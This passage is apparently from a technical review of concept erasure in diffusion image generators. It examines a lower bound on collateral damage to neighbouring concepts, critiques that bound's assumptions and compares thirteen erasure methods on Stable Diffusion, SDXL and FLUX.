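Volumes in a space with so many dimensions are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They run 50 prompt templates for the target and for each neighbour, then calculate the share of target vectors that lie within a set distance of some neighbour's vector. That distance is the typical distance between two target vectors. The estimate is 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". The vectors for mares alone cover 78% of the horse vectors, while each of the castle's six neighbours, such as "palace" and "fortress", covers 5% to 12% of the castle vectors.

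### The bound and its proof

The result is

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L,

where L is a smoothness constant. It limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change for each unit that the activation vector moves.

At a residual rate of 5%, the minimum error is 0.81 × 0.95 / L ≈ 0.77/L for erasing horses and 0.27 × 0.95 / L ≈ 0.26/L for erasing castles. With the same L, the minimum disturbance to other concepts is therefore three times as large for horses as for castles. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) can't occur together.

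The proof has four steps.

1. Take a prompt that made the original model draw a horse. Robust erasure lowers the probability of a horse from 1 to at most ε, a change of at least 1 − ε.
2. By the smoothness assumption, this requires the prompt's activation vector to move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. A share κ of the horse's extended region also belongs to other concepts. Assume that at least the same share of prompts for other concepts land in this common part, and that vectors there must move as far as the horse vectors.
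4. Even if no other vectors move at all, the average movement over prompts for other concepts is then at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

The formula doesn't depend on which weights a method changes or how it chooses them. If the assumptions hold, better engineering can reduce the damage to the minimum but not below it.

The value of κ depends on where the researchers measure it. At the tenth of the 50 generation steps, the estimate for the castle is 0.77, almost the same as the horse's 0.80. At other layers it ranges from 0 to 0.39. The ranking of the concepts is more stable, so κ is better for comparing targets than for calculating the absolute amount of damage.

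### Testing the assumptions

A single layer doesn't determine the final picture, because later layers also receive information that bypasses it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat L as a property of the whole network. They tested smoothness by changing prompts, with changes ranging from swapping in a synonym to naming an unrelated concept. The probability of drawing the original concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance.

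This test used only the original model, while the proof compares the original with an edited model on the same prompt. An edit that acts after the measured layer could remove the target without changing the vector, and then no value of L would satisfy the assumption. In an extreme case, a filter that discards finished pictures of horses would remove the horses but leave the activations and the donkeys unchanged.

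The researchers also assume that every successful erasure moves the target's vectors by some minimum distance. With L = 0.174 and a 5% residual rate, that minimum is about 5.5 units. Six methods that erased "horse" moved the horse vectors by roughly 6 to 16 units, consistent with that minimum. All six also moved neighbours such as ponies and donkeys farther than castles and cars.

SEOT, introduced in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024), fits less well. It suppresses an unwanted object by adjusting the prompt's text vectors during generation, without changing the model's weights. It kept the target out of 83% of images from prompts that named it, yet its effect was too small to measure at the later layer where Wang and colleagues compared movement across targets. This shows that a method can suppress a concept without much visible movement at a chosen layer, but SEOT isn't a counterexample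 to the theorem because it doesn't erase robustly.

The step from common volume to an average over prompts is the weakest part of the proof. The coefficient κ is a share of the horse's region, but the proof needs a share of the prompts for other concepts, which can be very different. The study's main list has 64 concepts besides "horse". Only seven of them are neighbours, and the researchers describe overlap with the rest as negligible. Even if every prompt for all seven neighbours fell in the common part, that would be only 11% of the prompts, while the proof assumes 81%.

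Averaging only over neighbours would make the assumption more plausible, but it still wouldn't follow from κ. For example, every horse vector could lie near some mare vector while most zebra vectors lie far from any horse vector.

The smoothness assumption causes another difficulty. Suppose one prompt always produces a horse and another always produces a donkey and never a horse. Their probabilities of producing a horse differ by 1, so their vectors must be at least 1/L apart. Erasing horses to a 5% residual rate requires moving the horse vectors by only 0.95/L, which is less than that gap, so in principle an edit could leave the donkey vectors in place. The proof rules this out by assuming that the minimum movement extends across the whole margin ρ. It justifies this only by saying that the movement is continuous, but continuous movement can still shrink to zero between the horses and the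 donkeys.

### Movement and harm

The bound also concerns movement in activation space, and a vector can move without making the pictures worse. Smoothness limits how much the output can change when a vector moves, but doesn't require any change. The table compares how far three methods moved the neighbours' vectors with how well the edited models still drew those neighbours. "Preserved" is the rate at which a classifier recognises the neighbours in the edited model's pictures, as a percentage of the rate for the original model.

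| Method | Movement, castle's neighbours | Preserved | Movement, dog's neighbours | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 128.4 | 83.0 | 235.4 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71.6 | 83.1 | 123.7 | 63.1 |
| STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0 | 257.0 | 1.8 |

When the target was "castle", ESD moved neighbouring concepts much farther than STEREO did but preserved them far better. When the target was "dog", the two methods moved the neighbours about equally far but had almost opposite results.

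Wang and colleagues' most direct check of the formula doesn't confirm it at any single layer. The check uses STEREO, which erased all five main targets almost completely. STEREO moved the neighbours of "dog" 3.4 times as far as those of "castle", and dog's overlap of 0.89 is 3.3 times castle's. These ratios nearly match, but the overlap comes from the middle layer and the movement from a later one. At that later layer, the estimated overlap is similar for "castle" (0.39) and "cat" (0.36), although STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's.

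### Thirteen methods compared

The main experiment tests generated images, so its results don't depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. They prompted each edited model for the target, its neighbours and unrelated controls such as "cactus". They also used indirect prompts, which describe a typical context for the target without naming it. A CLIP-based classifier then assigned each image one of 65 labels.

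One of the methods, TRUST, is closely related to SalUn. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, argue that a fixed saliency mask soon goes out of date because the neurons that matter for a concept change as the model learns to forget it. TRUST therefore reselects neurons throughout training. It generates images of the target, scores how well they match the prompt, uses the gradient of that score to find the cross-attention neurons that contribute most, and updates only those neurons.

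The table gives averages over the five targets. "Removed" is the percentage of images generated from prompts naming the target that the classifier labels as something else.

| Method | What it changes | Removed | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention weights, by direct calculation | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Text vectors, during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Weights, by fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
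| TRUST | Neurons associated with the target | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EraseDiff | Weights, balancing forgetting and retention | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Small added modules | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights, with adversarial training | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Text vectors, during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (four animals only) | Selected internal features, during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | The direction of noise removal, during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
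| SalUn | Weights selected by a saliency mask | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Cross-attention weights, by direct calculation | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Weights, with adversarial training | 99.8 | 18.0 |

On average, no method both removed more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. Damage was concentrated near the target. Twelve methods preserved more than 85% of unrelated controls, while the exception, STEREO, preserved 71%.

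Gentler methods leave the target easier to produce with indirect prompts. The original model produced the target in 58.7% of images from these prompts, compared with 24.5% after SEOT and 3.5% after STEREO. Preserving neighbouring concepts seems to conflict with suppressing the target in every context.

The comparison also shows that much of the damage is avoidable. With SLD, the target reappeared in only 0.5% of images from indirect prompts, and 58.8% of its neighbours were preserved. With RECE, the figures were 3.0% and 56.1%. Both methods did better than STEREO on both measures. Overlap can't explain a loss that another method avoids on the same model with the same targets. The best trade-offs in a comparison are only the best among the methods tested, and later methods may improve on them. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, reports that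 its method achieves a better balance than those it was compared with for celebrities, art styles and characters, though Wang and colleagues tested none of these categories.

Under STEREO, neighbour preservation fell steadily as overlap rose, from 32% for "castle" to 2% for "dog". The researchers later added "snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car", and across all ten targets the rank correlation between overlap and preservation was about −0.8. ESD showed no such pattern. Among the five main targets, it preserved the neighbours of "dog" best, though it also failed to remove a quarter of the dogs.

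A few methods passed both the 90% and 80% thresholds on individual targets. SEOT and AdvUnlearn did so for "castle", and ESD did so for "snake", which has an overlap of 0.37. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap can identify targets that a developer can erase cleanly. But ESD missed the preservation threshold for "fish", at an overlap of 0.52, by less than one point, so which targets count as cleanly erasable depends partly on where they set the threshold. SEOT's success with "castle" is also weak evidence of robustness, because it lowered the rate on indirect prompts only from 9.5% to 6.5%.

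### When a neighbour is part of the target

Many of the neighbours in this experiment are kinds of the thing being erased. All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs: puppies, Labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. Four of the seven neighbours of "horse" are horses: ponies, mares, stallions and foals. The neighbours of "snake", "fish" and "tree" are also all kinds of the thing being erased.

A developer who wants a model to stop drawing dogs would presumably want it to stop drawing Labradors too. By that standard, STEREO's 2% is a success, and ESD's 93.5% means it mostly removed the word "dog". The score counts the loss of Labradors as damage because the classifier treats "dog" and "Labrador" as separate labels. This also affects the apparent link between damage and overlap, since a concept overlaps with its own subtypes.

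Other damage falls on concepts a developer would want to keep. After erasing "horse", STEREO visibly degraded images of donkeys and zebras, and EraseBench found similar harm to related animals. But the averages don't separate these losses from the removal of subtypes, so they probably overstate how much robust erasure damages genuine neighbours.

### Tests on SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ESD on SDXL, whose structure is similar to the first model's, and on FLUX, which handles text and image information together. All figures except overlap are percentages.

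| Model and target | Overlap | Removed | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| SDXL, castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| SDXL, dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |
| FLUX, dog | – | 78 | 35.6 |
| FLUX, cat | – | 83 | 37.8 |
| FLUX, castle | – | 85 | 40.5 |

On SDXL, preservation fell as overlap rose. The target whose neighbours were damaged most was also the least thoroughly erased, so stronger erasure doesn't explain the trend. With only three targets, though, the trend could easily be due to chance. The first two rows are more encouraging than the Stable Diffusion results, because ESD removed both targets almost completely and passed the 80% threshold despite substantial overlap.

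FLUX has no layer matching the one used for the definitions. A substitute measure gave an overlap near 1 for every target, and even for airplanes and teapots, so it can't be used to test the predicted relationship. The damage was severe and local. At least 95% of the unrelated controls survived, but no more than about 40% of the neighbours did. The castle's neighbours were damaged almost as much as the animals' neighbours. The researchers used different ESD settings on each generator, which may explain some of the difference between SDXL and FLUX.

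### What the bound implies for minimal intervention

If the bound holds, it separates avoidable collateral damage from unavoidable damage. Suppose a method moves other concepts by an average of 2/L when it erases "horse" to a 5% residual rate. The minimum at that rate is 0.77/L, so a better-targeted edit could avoid up to 1.23/L of the movement. No mask, projection or penalty could avoid the remaining 0.77/L without raising the residual rate.

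When prompts named the target, TRUST and SalUn removed it about equally often, but TRUST preserved 76% of neighbouring concepts and SalUn 58%. SalUn therefore clearly did more damage than this amount of direct forgetting required. Better selection of what to update may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also use different losses.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* shows more specifically how an edit can avoid needless harm. Its method, CARE, changes activations in the cross-attention layers during generation. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes everything along the target's direction t, including features the target shares with other concepts. CARE instead uses the direction Σ⁻¹t, where Σ measures how much a sample of retained concepts varies in each direction, with a small constant added.

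Suppose Snoopy's direction is (1, 1), where the first component represents features common to cartoon characters and the second represents features of Snoopy alone. If retained characters vary by 4 in the first and hardly at all in the second, and the constant is 0.5, CARE's direction is (1/4.5, 1/0.5), or about (0.2, 2). The edit then acts almost entirely on the features specific to Snoopy.

CARE removed Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 4.4 instead of 5.7, so AdaVD's extra damage to Mickey was unnecessary. When the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE also protected SpongeBob better than AdaVD did, but the trade-off was that it removed Mickey less completely.

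The bound applies most directly to the version of minimal intervention that aims for small changes to activations. The behavioural version, which requires only that other outputs stay the same, may be less restricted. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result for each prompt as the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to the original while containing little evidence of the target. The solution multiplies the original probability of each image by exp(−βE) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. E measures how strongly an image shows the target, and β sets the strength of erasure.

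For example, suppose a prompt about a farm produces horses in 50% of images, donkeys in 30% and empty fields in 20%. If E is very large for horses and zero for everything else, the new distribution has 60% donkeys and 40% empty fields. A prompt that always produced donkeys still does. The new distribution therefore doesn't have to damage donkeys, provided that E can distinguish them from horses. In practice, George and colleagues calculate E from CLIP's similarity scores and penalise images that score above a threshold, so an image of a donkey that looks enough like a horse could still become less likely. Training a network to produce this distribution may also cause damage that the formula doesn't include.

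### Less overlap or a weaker demand

Overlap can vary between models. The estimated overlap for "castle" is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in SDXL. Wybitul and colleagues generally found less damage in language models trained to keep topics apart. A developer who can influence training may therefore be able to reduce the overlap κ, which restricting the edit later cannot do.

Accepting a higher residual rate also lowers the minimum damage. For "horse", allowing the target in up to half of the images reduces the minimum from 0.77/L to about 0.41/L. That rate may be acceptable for an art style that the developer only wants to make less common, but probably not for illegal images. Requiring erasure only for prompts that name the target is weaker still, and the theorem sets no minimum for this case because it assumes erasure for every prompt.

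Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, derive an exact trade-off for a simpler problem. They look for a data distribution that is far from an unwanted one and close to a wanted one, with distances measured by KL divergence. Let K be the divergence between the unwanted and the wanted distribution. If both are bell curves of the same shape but with different centres, reaching a removal level a above K costs at least

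(√a − √K)²

in divergence from the wanted distribution. Up to a = K, removal costs nothing.

With K = 4, for example, the minimum damage is 0 at a removal level of 4 and 1 at a level of 9. If the two distributions are closer together, with K = 1, the minimum damage at a level of 9 is 4. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) derives similar curves for several other families of distributions.

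In this setting, damage is unavoidable only when the developer requires more forgetting than retraining on just the wanted data would produce. A deletion request normally doesn't require that much, but removing hazardous knowledge might, because a retrained model could still work out some of the removed facts from related material.

The strictest demand is to remove every trace of a concept from a model's activations. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive this. If an activation vector contained no information about a person's gender but still determined their profession exactly, gender and profession would have to be statistically independent. When they aren't, any method that perfectly erases one must also remove some information about the other.
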